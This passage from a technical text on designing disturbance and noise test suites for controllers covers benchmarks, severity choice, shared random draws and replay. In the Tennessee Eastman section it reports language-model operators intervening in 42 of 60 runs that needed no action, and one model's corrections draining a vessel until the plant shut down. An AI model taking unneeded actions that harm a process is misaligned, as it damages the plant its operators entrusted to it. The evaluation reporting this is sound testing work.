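The same conflict exists in every feedback loop. The sensitivity function S = 1/(1 + L) has a counterpart, T = L/(1 + L), which gives the share of a sensor error that ends up in the state. The two always add up to 1:

S + T = 1

The two therefore cannot both be close to zero at the same frequency. For constant signals in the small plant, K = 14 lets through 7% of a disturbance and 93% of a sensor bias, while K = 4 lets through 20% and 80%.

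Feedback works in practice because disturbances are often slow and sensor noise is often fast, so a designer can make S small at low frequencies and T small at high ones. Averaging several readings is one way to reduce T at high frequencies, but the average lags behind the signal, which reintroduces some of the problems caused by delay. This approach fails when the sensor drifts slowly, because the controller cannot distinguish sensor drift from plant drift at low frequencies.

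For the same reason, a test report that gives the standard deviation s of the noise but not its correlation over time, ρ, doesn't describe the noise well enough to compare controllers. A sensor error that changes sign at every step reaches the state at 27% of its size with K = 4 and at 280% with K = 14, while a constant error reaches it at 80% and 93%. If the noise keeps its standard deviation of 0.2 but becomes correlated over time with ρ = 0.9, the combined error is 0.25 for K = 4 and 0.21 for K = 14, so the ranking switches back.

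### Random noise in the state instead of the sensor

Some papers use "noise" to mean random disturbances of the plant itself rather than sensor noise. In *To Learn or Not to Learn*, Schulte, Eichelbeck and Althoff (2026) tested a cart-pole under "velocity noise" and "state noise". Both randomly change the true state of the cart and pole, which the controller measures exactly.

Whether the noise enters the plant's state or its readings affects which controller has the lower error. If random numbers with a standard deviation of 0.2 are added to the small plant's state at each step instead of to its readings, the combined error with a unit step is 0.31 for K = 4 and 0.24 for K = 14. This reverses the ranking from the sensor test, which used the same random numbers.

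Schulte and colleagues wanted to predict, before any training, whether reinforcement learning would beat MPC on a given problem. To check their predictions, they tuned an MPC controller and trained two kinds of learning agent, PPO and SAC, with five training seeds each. The table gives the average cost, where lower is better:

| Condition | MPC | PPO | SAC | Seeds where the better agent beat MPC |
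|---|---|---|---|---|
| Velocity noise, within ±0.01 | 101.4 | 131.6 | 103.5 | 0 of 5 |
| State noise, within ±0.002 on all four states | 88.0 | 251.3 | 93.3 | 0 of 5 |
| Unmodelled friction and uneven track | 104.2 | diverged | 96.3 | 5 of 5 |

SAC lost to MPC by only 2% and 6% under random noise, while PPO did much worse and varied widely between seeds. SAC beat MPC when the true plant had friction and slopes that the MPC's model left out. An agent can learn to anticipate the force from friction and slopes because it depends on the cart's position and velocity, but independent random noise has no pattern to learn.

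The experiment also compared the ordinary MPC with an ideal version that knew every future disturbance in advance. Under state noise, the ideal version's cost was 88% lower on average. Much of the cost caused by random noise was therefore avoidable, but only for a controller that knew the sequence. A suite that replays one fixed sequence could, in principle, allow a controller to learn it. Because every controller in this experiment had perfect readings, the results do not show whether MPC would keep its lead with a bad sensor.

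### A racing benchmark with one severity factor

In *CAPE*, Ali, Arrafi and colleagues (2026) apply sensor noise and disturbances together. Their benchmark simulates 1:43-scale race cars with five controllers. Two of these, PID (proportional-integral-derivative control) and a nonlinear feedback law called RISE, respond to the current and past error. The other three are nominal, adaptive and robust versions of nonlinear MPC, which plans with a learned model of the car. The benchmark offers three such models, including the researchers' own EPM (enhanced physics model).

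The sensor noise is proportional to the signal. At 3%, a speed reading of 2 metres per second has an error with a standard deviation of 0.06 metres per second. The noise would vanish as a measured quantity approached zero, so the researchers add small constants. Proportional noise suits some sensors, but the researchers also apply it to the car's position on the map. This makes position readings more accurate near the map's origin, so moving the origin would change the test.

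A single factor η sets the severity. It runs from 0 to 5 in steps of 0.5, and each unit adds 1% of measurement noise and 2% of random disturbance to the car's motion. With η at 1 or more, four further troubles are present at a fixed setting:

- a steering delay of about 20 milliseconds
- a drifting bias in the heading and turning-rate sensors
- a crosswind
- errors in the car's mass, tyre stiffness and friction limits

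Going from η = 0 to η = 1 therefore changes six things at once, while going from 1 to 5 changes only two.

The EPM results include a reversal like the one in the small plant. At η = 0, PID finished a lap in 6.26 seconds and robust MPC took 6.64, so a clean test would have ranked PID higher. But PID failed to finish at every level from η = 2 upwards, whereas robust MPC finished at all levels and took 7.26 seconds at η = 5. Because the tests varied only the single factor η, we cannot tell whether PID failed because of the noise, the disturbances or their combination with the delay. A suite would need runs with each problem alone and with all of them together to identify the cause.

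Failures did not always increase with severity. Adaptive MPC with one of the older car models failed at η = 1.5, finished from 2 to 3.5, failed at 4 and 4.5, and finished again at 5. A score based only on the highest level completed would hide these failures. Ali and colleagues describe repeated runs with different seeds, but their table of lap results gives one outcome per level, so chance may explain part of the pattern. Using the same random draws at every level and changing only their scale would reduce the effect of chance, though a nonlinear loop could still fail at a low level and pass at a higher one.

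The comparison between car models needs more caution than the comparison between controllers. In the main tests, the simulated car runs on the same learned model that the MPC uses for planning, so changing the model also changes the plant. EPM may have finished all 33 MPC runs partly because its simulated car was easier to control. In an additional test, the researchers chose the planning model and the simulated car separately. The car stayed closest to the racing line when EPM was used for both, and it left the track when the planning model was mismatched. This is evidence that an accurate model helps, but a planner with a perfect copy of its plant has an advantage it would not have on a real car.

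### Controllers that ignore their sensors

The controller with K = 0 scored perfectly in the noise-only test because it never used its readings. A controller that follows a fixed plan without using sensor readings is called *open-loop*. None of the errors in the table of sensor faults affect it, but it cannot correct for any disturbance.

Raffin, Sigaud and colleagues (2023), in *An Open-Loop Baseline for Reinforcement Learning Locomotion Tasks*, showed how well such a controller can score. In their method, each joint of a simulated walker, runner or swimmer follows a wave:

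desired position = a sin(θ + φ) + b

The angle θ advances at one speed while the leg swings and at another while the leg is on the ground. An automatic search sets the sizes, offsets, phase shifts and speeds by trying many combinations and keeping those with the best total score. The computer could calculate all the desired positions before the robot moves.

On five standard tasks without noise, this open-loop baseline did about as well as PPO overall with roughly 800 times fewer parameters. SAC did much better on four of the five. On the simulated cheetah, for example, SAC scored 10,538 and the open-loop controller 2,400. On the fifth, the swimmer, the open-loop controller scored 356 and SAC 240.

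The researchers then corrupted one entry in the controllers' observations in three ways: Gaussian noise of increasing size, a reading stuck at 0, and a reading stuck at 5. The open-loop controller's score did not change. SAC's score fell quickly. PPO and a simpler learning method called ARS held up best among the learned controllers but still lost performance. In another test, random pushes of 5 newtons hit the robot about 50 times per run. These did hurt the open-loop controller, so a suite with only sensor faults would have missed its main weakness.

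Training can produce a milder form of the same behaviour. In a further experiment, Raffin and colleagues trained SAC with noise on the affected sensor, and it learned to disregard that sensor and coped much better with the noise. They conclude that ordinary SAC had become sensitive to a sensor that was not essential for these tasks. On the cart-pole, by contrast, Glossop and colleagues found that training with observation noise almost completely ruined the controller. A likely reason is that a controller cannot balance a pole without knowing where the pole is.

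A high score under sensor noise can mean that a controller filters its readings well or that it does not use them. Replacing a reading with a constant in an otherwise noise-free run helps distinguish the two. If the score stays the same, the controller does not depend on that sensor under those conditions. The run should include a push or a change of target, because a sensor that is unnecessary in steady walking can be vital in a stumble.

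The open-loop controller also relied on some sensing, because a conventional inner loop measured the joint angles and turned the desired positions into torques. The researchers treated this loop as part of the plant. They added noise to the learned controllers' observations, not to the inner loop's measurements. The result therefore covers faults in the policy's observations, but a faulty joint sensor on a real robot could also disrupt the inner loop.

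Ignoring the sensors can even be an advantage when the simulator is inaccurate. The researchers trained SAC and an open-loop controller, which ignores the sensors, for a cat-sized, four-legged robot with springs in its joints. They trained both in simulation, without varying the simulated conditions. SAC was faster in simulation, at 0.81 metres per second compared with 0.55. On the real robot, SAC reached 0.04 metres per second and the open-loop controller 0.36. SAC had learned rapid, jerky commands that did not carry over to the real motors, while the open-loop controller's waves were smooth by design. However, the robot could not have recovered from a fall with the open-loop controller.

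## Choosing the scenarios and how severe to make them

The standard signals and sensor errors allow far more tests than anyone can run, so a tester has to decide which to include and how strong to make them. A sensible order of work is:

1. State the operating range: the targets, loads and surroundings in which the controller will have to work.
2. List the hazards within that range.
3. Turn each hazard into a signal and choose where it enters the loop.
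4. Set the size of each signal from records or rules.
5. Raise the size until a reference controller fails.
6. Add combinations.
7. Add runs without any disturbance.
8. Check that at least one controller can pass each scenario.

### From hazards to signals

Take a thermostat in an office. Its operating range might be targets from 18 to 22 °C, outdoor temperatures from −10 to 15 °C and up to 40 people in the room. The caretaker could probably name most of the hazards, and each one corresponds to a signal:

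| Hazard | Signal | Entry point | Source for its size |
|---|---|---|---|
| A door stands open for ten minutes | Pulse | Plant | Door sensor |
| A cold front arrives | Ramp that levels off | Plant | Weather records |
| Nights are colder than days | Sine wave with a period of 24 hours | Plant | Weather records |
| Sun shines on the thermometer | Bias for part of the day | Observation | A second thermometer |
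| The heating valve sticks | Frozen command | Action | Maintenance records |

Starting from the hazards helps avoid gaps in the tests. A tester who starts from the signals available in the software may run many tests with step disturbances and white noise but never test a sticking valve.

### Setting the severity

With ten winters of weather records, a tester could use the steepest temperature drop of a typical winter and the steepest of all ten. The records give little information about rarer events. Sometimes a rule sets the disturbance size instead, as the aviation rule does for gusts. Where there are no records or rule, as when pushing a humanoid robot, the tester has to justify the size in some other way.

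A suite should also include disturbance sizes inside and outside the controller's training range and report the two groups separately. *Control-Informed Reinforcement Learning for Chemical Processes* (2024) combines a neural network with a PID controller. Training included several step changes in a feed concentration, and the test used a step within their range. The combined controller did better than a plain network, which the paper presents as evidence of robustness to unmodelled disturbances. But the test shows only that the controller can interpolate between disturbances like those in its training.

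Records show which disturbances are realistic, but a reference controller is needed to show which are difficult. In the small plant, suppose the actuator cannot push harder than 2 in either direction, a limit that engineers call *saturation*. The reference is the proportional controller with K = 4, the sensor is perfect, and a run passes if the state stays within 0.3 of the target for 50 steps. The table also includes K = 14 for comparison:

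| Step disturbance | State settles at, K = 4 | State settles at, K = 14 |
|---|---|---|
| 1.0 | 0.20 (pass) | 0.07 (pass) |
| 1.4 | 0.28 (pass) | 0.09 (pass) |
| 1.6 | 0.32 (fail) | 0.11 (pass) |
| 2.2 | 0.44 (fail) | 0.20 (pass) |
| 2.5 | 0.50 (fail) | 0.50 (fail) |

The reference controller fails when the disturbance step is larger than 1.5. Once the actuator is at its limit, the state settles at the size of the disturbance minus 2, so every controller fails above about 2.3. Steps between 1.5 and 2.3 are the most useful for finding a controller that improves on the reference. Smaller steps are worth keeping because they reveal regressions.

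Running every severity level is safer than stopping at the first failure, as the uneven results in the racing benchmark showed. The tester should also set the levels before running the learned controller, to avoid choosing ones that happen to suit it.

### Combinations and the budget

Five signals, three injection points, six severities and ten noise seeds make 900 runs, which take 15 hours at one minute each. Apart from the noise, each run has only one disturbance, but some failures need two, such as the small plant's failure when the disturbance grew while the sensor was frozen.

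The five signals and three injection points give 15 different disturbances, which make 105 pairs. Each member of a pair can have any of six severities, so there are 36 versions of each pair:

| Disturbances at once | Runs with ten seeds | Time at one minute per run |
|---|---|---|
| One | 900 | 15 hours |
| Two | 105 × 36 × 10 = 37,800 | 26 days |
| Three | 455 × 216 × 10 = 982,800 | nearly two years |

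Testing at 16 operating points instead of one would multiply every figure in the table by 16.

The simplest way to reduce the number of runs is to test pairs at a single severity, which takes 1,050. Another is to test only the pairs that the hazard list connects. A cold front and an open door can easily happen together, and people may even be more likely to leave the heating on full when they do.

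A screening design needs even fewer runs. If each of the 15 disturbances is either on or off, 16 suitably arranged runs are enough for every pair to occur together four times. One run has no disturbances and the other 15 have eight each. With ten seeds, this takes 160 runs. However, eight simultaneous disturbances may defeat any controller, and it is impossible to tell from a failure alone which of the eight caused it.

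### Runs without a disturbance

An undisturbed run shows whether the controller causes trouble when it has nothing to correct, and it provides a baseline for judging the disturbed runs. *The Informational Cost of Agency* (Hafez, Reid and Nazeri, 2026) reports a large experiment that is weaker because it has no undisturbed run.

The researchers trained 21 agents to make a simulated cheetah run, 11 with SAC and 10 with PPO. They then exposed every agent to eight disturbances, for 168 trials in total:

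- noise of 1%, 3% or 4% on the actions
- noise of 1% or 3% on the observations
- a force of 5 or 10 newtons on the torso
- a 10% increase in gravity

Each trial began with 14 undisturbed episodes, and the disturbance was present from the 15th episode to the 50th. The researchers wanted to know whether a monitor could notice the change. One monitor watched the reward. The other watched how well observations and actions predicted what happened next, using

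P = I(S, A; S′) / (H(S) + H(A) + H(S′))

Here S is the observation, A is the action and S′ is the next observation. H measures the uncertainty in a quantity, and I measures how much knowing S and A reduces the uncertainty about S′. The second monitor also tracked three related quantities. Each monitor raised an alarm when any quantity it tracked moved more than three standard deviations from its average in the undisturbed episodes.

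The reward monitor detected 44.0% of the disturbances, and the other monitor detected 89.3%. More than half of the disturbances did not change the reward enough to trigger an alarm, so a test suite that scores controllers by reward would probably need stronger disturbances to separate good controllers from bad ones.

The higher figure is hard to interpret because the researchers did not measure false alarms on separate undisturbed runs. If a measurement follows a normal distribution, about one reading in 370 is more than three standard deviations from the mean. Each trial had roughly 700 readings after the disturbance began, and a single stray reading in any of the four quantities counted as a detection. Some alarms would therefore be likely even if nothing had changed. The false-alarm rate is hard to calculate because the readings overlap and the four quantities are related, but one undisturbed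 trial per agent, 21 extra runs in total, would have given an estimate. Hafez and colleagues, who work at the company Semarx Research and proposed the measure, acknowledge the missing test. They also used only one simulated robot.

### Can any controller pass?

If every controller fails a scenario, the scenario may be impossible. In the small plant, the actuator's limit determines whether it is, but for most plants nobody can work this out by hand. The practical alternative is to find at least one controller that passes.

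Betten, Mazouni and colleagues (2025), in *Reusable Test Suites for Reinforcement Learning*, turn this check into a method for selecting tests. A test consists of a starting state and a seed. An automated search supplies the candidates, and a group of trained policies attempts each one. Its difficulty score is

difficulty = (number of policies that fail) / (number of policies)

if at least one policy passes, and 0 if none does. With the two controllers in the small plant's table, a step of 1.0 scores 0 because both pass, a step of 1.6 scores 1/2, and a step of 2.5 scores 0 because both fail.

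The method sorts the candidate tests into a grid and keeps the hardest one in each cell, because selecting only by difficulty could fill the suite with near-copies of one hard test. One axis measures variation in the states the policies encounter, and the other measures how confident the policies are in their actions.

Betten and colleagues tried the method on simplified versions of four Atari games. They used 15 policies to select tests and 20 others to measure how difficult those tests were. A policy failed a test if its game ended within ten steps. The 20 policies failed these tests more often than tests selected because one policy failed them, by 5 to 23 percentage points depending on the game and on how the search generated candidates. Adding policies to the selection group made the tests harder, but by less each time.

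The grid made the tests more varied in three of the four games. In Space Invaders, the policies encountered about 31 different observations per test with the grid, compared with 2.3 when the tests were just the 2,500 hardest. In Breakout, the simplest game, the grid slightly reduced the variety.

Between about 40% and 90% of the candidates proved solvable. The rest may have been impossible, or just too hard for the available policies. The method discards both kinds, so the suite cannot contain a test that only a future, better controller would pass. Adding a planner with perfect knowledge of the disturbance to the selection group might recover some of these tests. The failure rate on such a suite is a poor estimate of the failure rate in use, because the method selects hard tests. Estimating that rate requires random samples of the conditions of use.

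### The Tennessee Eastman process

Process engineers have shared a numbered list of disturbances since the 1990s. *A plant-wide industrial process control problem* (Downs and Vogel, 1993) describes a simulated chemical plant with 12 valves and 41 measurements, based on a real process. A reactor turns four gases (A, C, D and E) into two liquid products, and other equipment separates the products and recycles the leftover gas. According to Downs and Skogestad, the purpose was to let researchers compare different approaches. The plant is unstable, and without control it runs from its standard starting point for at most just over three hours before shutting down.

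| Disturbance | Type | Examples |
|---|---|---|
| 1–7 | Step | Reactor cooling water changes temperature (4), feed A is lost (6) |
| 8–12 | Random variation | Composition or temperature of a feed |
| 13 | Slow drift | Speed of the reactions |
| 14–15 | Sticking valve | Cooling water for the reactor (14) and the condenser (15) |
| 16–20 | "Unknown" | Heat transfer in the reactor (17) |
| 21–28 | Random variation, added in 2015 | Feed pressures |

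The additions come from Bathelt, Ricker and Jelali, in *Revision of the Tennessee Eastman Process Model*. They also identified some of the disturbances that the original list leaves unexplained, and let users scale each disturbance from 0% to 100%. In the revised code, the random variations no longer depend on the numerical method used to compute the simulation.

Some entries in the list add little information. *Exercise 14*, a teaching exercise on the plant, leaves out disturbances 10, 12 and 15 because their results resemble those of 9, 11 and 14. These omissions are reasonable for the exercise's conventional control schemes, but a learned controller could respond differently to two disturbances that produce similar results under a conventional one. The exercise also includes four target changes that Downs and Vogel suggested, such as a 15% cut in production.

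Even a very short list can include disturbances that differ widely in severity. *MIMO and Multi-Group Comparison Problem in Process Control* (2026), a study of plant monitoring, uses only two: the loss of feed A, which severely upsets the reactions, and a change in the temperature of the reactor's cooling water, which the existing control loop can handle. By contrast, Reinartz, Kulahci and Ravn (2021), in *An extended Tennessee Eastman simulation dataset for fault-detection and decision support systems*, simulated 28 faults at different sizes in six operating modes.

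### A language model in the control room

Researchers have applied learned controllers to this plant for several years. *Specialized Deep Residual Policy Safe Reinforcement Learning-Based Controller* (2023), for example, starts from recorded expert control and then uses reinforcement learning. Alhazmi (2026), in *Large reasoning models for abnormal situation management in safety-critical industrial processes*, used a language model as the control-room operator. The model can change the targets of the conventional control loops, switch on two ready-made protective components or shut the plant down, but it cannot move valves directly.

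The suite has 13 scenarios, each with three noise seeds, for 39 runs of up to 48 simulated hours. Alhazmi set the severities before testing any language model, using two conventional controllers. The baseline had the protective components switched off, and the reference had them switched on. The scenarios fall into three groups:

- In five, the baseline copes and the right action is to do nothing.
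- In five, the baseline trips the plant's automatic shutdown but the reference keeps it running.
- In three, the operator asks for a different product mix that the baseline cannot deliver.

Each scenario had to meet its group's requirement with every seed. The second group therefore contains only disturbances that are too severe for one controller but manageable for another.

The loss of feed A appears in two groups of Alhazmi's suite. The baseline copes with it at normal production, but the same loss shuts the plant down at maximum production. *On the Feasibility of Distinguishing Between Process Disturbances and Intrusions* (2017) calls this disturbance one of the most difficult on the list. The two papers may use different control schemes and severities, but Alhazmi's suite shows that a disturbance's difficulty depends on the operating point.

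The baseline stayed within the plant's safety limits in 24 of 39 runs, and the reference did so in all 39. Claude Sonnet 5 stayed within the limits in all 39 runs at high reasoning effort and in 38 at low effort. DeepSeek-V4-Flash did so in 39 and GLM-5.2 in 37. In the 15 runs where the baseline failed, a simple table of scripted rules did as well as the best models. However, it identified the cause in only two of those runs, while Sonnet at high effort identified it in all 15.

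The suite is therefore hard enough to make the baseline fail but too easy to rank the language models, as Alhazmi acknowledges. It also has no sensor faults and no situations that the ready-made components can't handle. A harder version could include both, as long as some controller can still pass.

The scenarios that need no action exposed a failure that a suite made up only of emergencies would have missed. The four model configurations intervened in 42 of 60 such runs, and in 41 of those the intervention did no serious harm. In the other run, GLM-5.2 misdiagnosed a temporary variation in a feed as a compound fault, and its corrections drained a vessel until the plant shut down.

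### Weather files for a wastewater plant

Benchmark Simulation Model No. 1 (BSM1) provides fixed records of the water flowing into a simulated treatment plant, rather than a list of separate faults. The plant has five tanks in series, where bacteria break down pollution, followed by a settling tank. COST, a European research programme, supplied three inflow files, for dry, rainy and stormy weather.

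*Representation Evaluation Block-based Teacher-Student Network for the Industrial Quality-relevant Performance Modeling* (2021) uses two weeks of data from the dry-weather file (1,344 entries, one every 15 minutes). The paper trains a network to monitor the plant and notes that an error in the second tank's nitrate sensor affects the whole process, because a controller acts on that reading. None of the three weather files contains such an error, so a tester has to add it separately.

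The larger BSM2 benchmark has a longer inflow record. *Predictive control of wastewater treatment plants as energy-autonomous water resource recovery facilities* (2025) uses a full year of it, with the flow, the temperature and 13 chemical concentrations. During rain and storms, the flow suddenly rises while the pollution becomes more dilute. A record automatically includes this combination, which a suite that varied one quantity at a time would miss. But a record contains only the storms its makers put into it, and simply doubling the flow may produce a storm that could never happen.

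The first of these two papers is about monitoring, and the second uses predictive control with a conventional model of the plant. Both show how the inflow records work as disturbances, but neither covers how a learned controller would perform under them.

Anyone who rebuilds a benchmark in new software also has to check that the new version behaves like the original. *QSDsan* (2022) presents a program for designing sanitation systems and compares its version of BSM1 with an established one over 50 simulated days. The comparison used a constant inflow and no feedback control, so it could not reveal differences that appear only in a storm or with a controller running.

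### A distillation column as a worked example

The language-model supervisor that Rosenthal tested on a distillation column shows how all these choices fit together. The simulated column has 40 stages and separates a mixture of two liquids. The lighter liquid should leave the top at 99% purity, and the liquid leaving the bottom should contain only 1% of it. The suite varies five things:

| Choice | Values |
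|---|---|
| Feed flow, compared with normal | 80%, 90%, 110%, 120% |
| Share of the lighter liquid in the feed | 45%, 47.5%, 52.5%, 55% |
| Scenario | Feed flow up or down 20%, feed composition up or down 10%, new purity target |
| Start | Away from the purity targets, or already on them |
| Seed | Ten per combination |

The first two rows give a grid of 16 operating points, and the complete suite has 16 × 5 × 2 × 10 = 1,600 runs. Each run simulates an hour, with the disturbance starting after five minutes.

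The two kinds of start account for the reversal in ranking mentioned earlier. The table shows the accumulated error that 95% of the results stayed below:

| Start | Language model | Linear MPC |
|---|---|---|
| Away from the targets | 58.55 | 162.08 |
| On the targets, then disturbed | 3.90 | 0.38 |

A suite with only one kind of start would have produced a clear but misleading winner. Adding up the errors would also have favoured the language model, because the errors in the first row are much larger than the rest.

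The advantage in the first row needs some caution. About 416 of the 800 runs that started away from the targets failed, so the comparison may mostly reflect the easier cases. Rosenthal raises this concern about a second language model, which failed in 767 of 800 runs, but it seems to apply to the first one too. In addition, the baseline was an MPC controller with fixed tuning and a linear model, which is least accurate far from its normal operating point. A nonlinear MPC might have reduced the gap.

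Part of the language model's poor result in the second row came from its instructions. At one operating point, a 20% increase in feed flow moved the column off target, and in six of ten runs the model used the disturbed state as its new target. After Rosenthal added one clarifying instruction, the model did this in none of ten runs, and the median error fell from 6.40 to 0.126. He tried the new prompt at only three operating points and kept the original results as his main results.

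Rosenthal also discloses that the test program never applied one of the five scenarios. The scenario should have raised the purity target at the top of the column by 0.5%, but the target stayed at its normal value. The suite therefore had four feed disturbances and, by accident, one scenario with no disturbance. This affected 320 of the 1,600 runs. In half of them, the controller started away from its targets and still had to reach them, but in the other 160 it had nothing to do.

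A tester can catch this kind of mistake by running each scenario with and without its intended change, using the same controller and noise. If the results are identical, the change probably never reached the control loop.

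## Repeating a run exactly, and what that makes possible

A difference between two runs means little unless repeating a run with the same controller, disturbance and noise gives the same result. Testers use exact replay to trace failures, check retrained controllers against old ones and compare different controllers fairly. Exact replay is easy to break, sometimes with a single extra draw from the random number generator.

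### Tracing a failure

A tester who can replay a failed run can record more signals the second time, or change one condition and see whether the failure disappears. With a sensor that rounded to the nearest 0.5, the small plant exceeded its limit of 0.3 at step 6. In a replay with a perfect sensor, it settled at 0.2, so the rounding caused the failure.

Replay also lets us compare what different controllers were doing at the same moment of the same disturbance. In *RAYA*, Mahajan, Chen and colleagues (2026) tested ways of saving a drone or a model race car that is about to fail. Their controller, also called RAYA, is an MPC planner that takes into account a learned estimate of how close the robot is to failing. A common alternative is a safety filter, which corrects the command after the planner has chosen it.

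In one simulated flight, the learned estimate triggered a response after 0.75 seconds. At 0.85 seconds, the filter first failed to find a correction within the drone's limits. The drones with the filter and with plain MPC both failed at 5.45 seconds, so the trouble had apparently begun more than four seconds earlier. RAYA completed the 14-second flight.

### Checking a new version against the old one

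*ReForge* (He and Liu, 2026) requires a replay before every update of a video-streaming controller. The controller picks the quality of the next piece of video as network speed changes. A short set of rules decides which of five existing controllers makes that choice, and a language model rewrites the rules whenever a new type of network appears.

The simulator then replays 8,192 viewing sessions on every network served so far, with the old rules and with the new ones. The score rises with picture quality and falls with stalls and changes in quality. The new rules replace the old ones only if the average score increases by at least 0.01 and no network's score falls more than 0.01 below its best so far.

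After four new networks were added, the average test score over all nine sets of network recordings rose from 1.427 to 1.794. On the five original sets, it hardly changed (from 1.583 to 1.581). He and Liu also retrained a small neural network to choose among the five controllers. Its final score on the original sets was 1.436 without the check and 1.548 with it. Over all nine sets, however, it scored slightly higher without the check (1.518 compared with 1.496), probably because the check also blocked updates that would have helped on the newer networks.

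Comparing two versions of a controller run by run reveals changes that don't show up in an average. Mahajan and colleagues adapted their controller to the small processor of a 35-gram drone, which meant storing some quantities less precisely. They then replayed 4,200 simulated flights with both versions. Survival went from 40.83% to 40.86%, which is one extra flight, but 27 flights ended differently. The adapted version must therefore have survived 14 flights that the original did not and introduced 13 new failures, which are the flights to inspect.

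### The gain from shared random draws

Giving every compared controller the same random draws is known as using *common random numbers*. Let A and B be the scores of two controllers in one run each. The variance of the difference between them is

Var(A − B) = Var(A) + Var(B) − 2 Cov(A, B)

With separate draws, the two scores are unrelated and the covariance is zero. With shared draws, a hard gust lowers both scores, so the covariance is positive and the difference varies less. Suppose that both scores have a standard deviation of 10 and that shared draws give them a correlation of 0.9:

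1. Each variance is 10² = 100.
2. The covariance is 0.9 × 10 × 10 = 90.
3. With separate draws, the variance of the difference is 100 + 100 = 200.
4. With shared draws, it is 200 − 180 = 20.

The standard error of the average difference over n pairs of runs is √(V/n), where V is this variance. Reaching a standard error of 1 takes 200 pairs with separate draws and 20 with shared ones. Separate error bars on each controller's average don't reflect this improvement, so the analyst has to subtract the scores seed by seed and then calculate the spread of the differences.

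The size of the gain depends on how similarly the two controllers respond. In the small plant, let the score be the state at step 50 with independent sensor noise:

| Gains compared | Correlation with shared noise | Variance of the difference, relative to separate noise |
|---|---|---|
| K = 4 and K = 5 | 0.99 | 2% |
| K = 4 and K = 14 | 0.60 | 68% |

Shared draws help most when a tester compares a controller with a slightly changed version of itself. The difference in performance is then small, and detecting it with separate draws would take many runs. Shared draws would be worse than separate ones if the two controllers' results were negatively correlated, but this is unlikely when the same gusts disturb both.

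He and Liu's streaming tests need this gain. Even over 8,192 sessions, a new seed typically moves a single controller's average score by 0.026, more than twice the 0.01 that their check has to detect. Most of that variation cancels because the old and new rules face identical sessions.

In the robot-recovery study, Mahajan and colleagues generated 100 placements of slippery patches for each of 30 driving conditions before the tests and reused them for every controller. The drone tests also used the same disturbance seeds for every controller. With the learned estimate inside the planner, 37.48% of flights survived (95% confidence interval 33.36% to 41.67%). With the same estimate in a filter after the planner, 34.45% survived. The gap of about 3 points is smaller than the uncertainty in the first figure, but sharing the seeds narrowed the interval for the gap itself to between 2.14 and 3.90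 points.

With separate draws, that interval would have been about 5.9 points either side instead of 0.9, assuming the filter's survival rate was about as uncertain as the other one. Matching the precision of the shared draws would then have taken roughly 45 times as many flights.

The survival rates are less certain than you would expect from 4,200 flights. If the flights were independent, the interval would be about 1.5 points either side instead of 4. The drone tests appear to reuse the same 100 seeds across all 42 combinations of wind strength and flight condition, so one unlucky seed affects many flights. Shared seeds are good for comparing controllers, but estimating how often a controller will fail requires many different seeds.

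The same idea can be used to train controllers. In *PEGASUS*, Ng and Jordan (2000) draw a set of starting states and random numbers in advance and score every candidate controller on that set. The average score then depends only on the controller's parameters, so an ordinary optimisation method can search for the best parameters. They also prove that, if the class of controllers is simple enough, a large enough set gives every controller in the class a score close to its true average.

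### Keeping the random numbers aligned

Setting the same seed does not guarantee the same noise. The simple generator from the first section gives 6, 1, 8, 11, 10, 5, 12 from seed 7. Suppose that the sensor and the controller share this generator. One controller uses no random numbers. The other draws one after every sensor reading, perhaps to choose between two equally good actions. The sensor noise is then:

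| Step | Controller draws nothing | Controller draws one number per step |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | −0.015 | −0.015 |
| 1 | −0.065 | 0.005 |
| 2 | 0.005 | 0.025 |
| 3 | 0.035 | 0.045 |

The first controller gets noise that jumps around, while the second gets noise closer to a steady drift, even though "seed 7" would appear in both test reports.

The controllers in *Think Fast, Plan Selectively* could easily run into this problem. The full planner tries 512 candidate plans at each step, while the fast network that imitates it tries none. The proposed controller switches between the two. In one setting, it used the planner on 18% of steps in undisturbed physics tasks and on 45% of steps under disturbance. The paper's separate generator for disturbances matters because nobody could predict how many random numbers this controller would draw.

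Runs that end early cause a similar problem. If the whole suite shares one random number generator and a controller crashes at step 12 of a 50-step scenario, every later scenario starts at a different point in the generator's sequence and so gets different noise.

There are several ways to keep the draws aligned:

- **Stored arrays.** The tester generates the noise and disturbances once and saves them, with one value per step and channel. This also protects the suite from changes in the generator's software, but the arrays have to cover the longest possible run.
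- **Isolated generators.** The disturbance, each sensor and the controller get separate generators, which restart at the beginning of every scenario. The draws can still slip if a generator produces a number only under some condition, for example only while a sensor is working.
- **Indexed draws.** A fixed formula turns the seed, scenario, step and channel into a random-looking number. The noise for step 30 of scenario 12 is then the same whatever happened before, and adding another sensor leaves the existing noise unchanged.

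He and Liu use indexed draws, in which their simulator computes every random quantity from the seed and the index numbers of the environment, session and piece of video. This lets a graphics processor run thousands of sessions side by side and produce exactly the same sessions as an ordinary processor. It evaluates 8,192 sessions in 0.53 seconds instead of 220, which makes it practical to check every update.

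Aligned draws still don't always produce identical disturbances. In *Think Fast, Plan Selectively*, the sensor noise and the sudden kicks to the robot's velocity scale with the spread of the robot's signals during the run. A controller that moves the robot more can therefore face larger disturbances from the same draws. To keep disturbances equal, a test suite has to fix their absolute size.

The controller's own random choices need a seed too, but some controllers don't let you set one. For example, a language model on a provider's servers, like the one in Rosenthal's distillation tests, may produce different outputs for the same prompt on different days.

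### How a rounding error becomes a different outcome

Even with identical inputs and random numbers, two runs can differ because computers round, and the order of operations can change the rounded result. In standard double-precision arithmetic, (0.1 + 0.2) + 0.3 gives 0.6000000000000001, while 0.1 + (0.2 + 0.3) gives 0.6. Chance, Ghobrial and colleagues (2021) point out in *On Determinism of Game Engines used for Simulation-based Autonomous Vehicle Verification* that a program makes the same rounding errors every time if the hardware, settings and order of operations stay the same.

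When thousands of small processors on parallel hardware contribute to one sum, the program may add their results in the order they finish, which can vary from run to run.

The differences start at around 10⁻¹⁶, and whether they shrink or grow depends on the control loop. In the small plant with K = 4, any gap between two runs halves at every step, so it soon vanishes. In an unstable system, the gap grows. If it doubles every 10 steps, it reaches 0.01 after about 465 steps, because growing by a factor of 10¹⁴ takes about 46.5 doublings. At 50 steps per second, that is a little over nine seconds. More precise arithmetic helps little, since a starting gap a thousand times smaller would delay this by only about 100 steps.

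Contact can make two nearly identical runs diverge faster. A tiny difference in position may determine whether a foot lands just before or just after the edge of a step, and the two runs then continue quite differently. Runs close to failure are often the most worth replaying, but they also tend to be the hardest to replay exactly.

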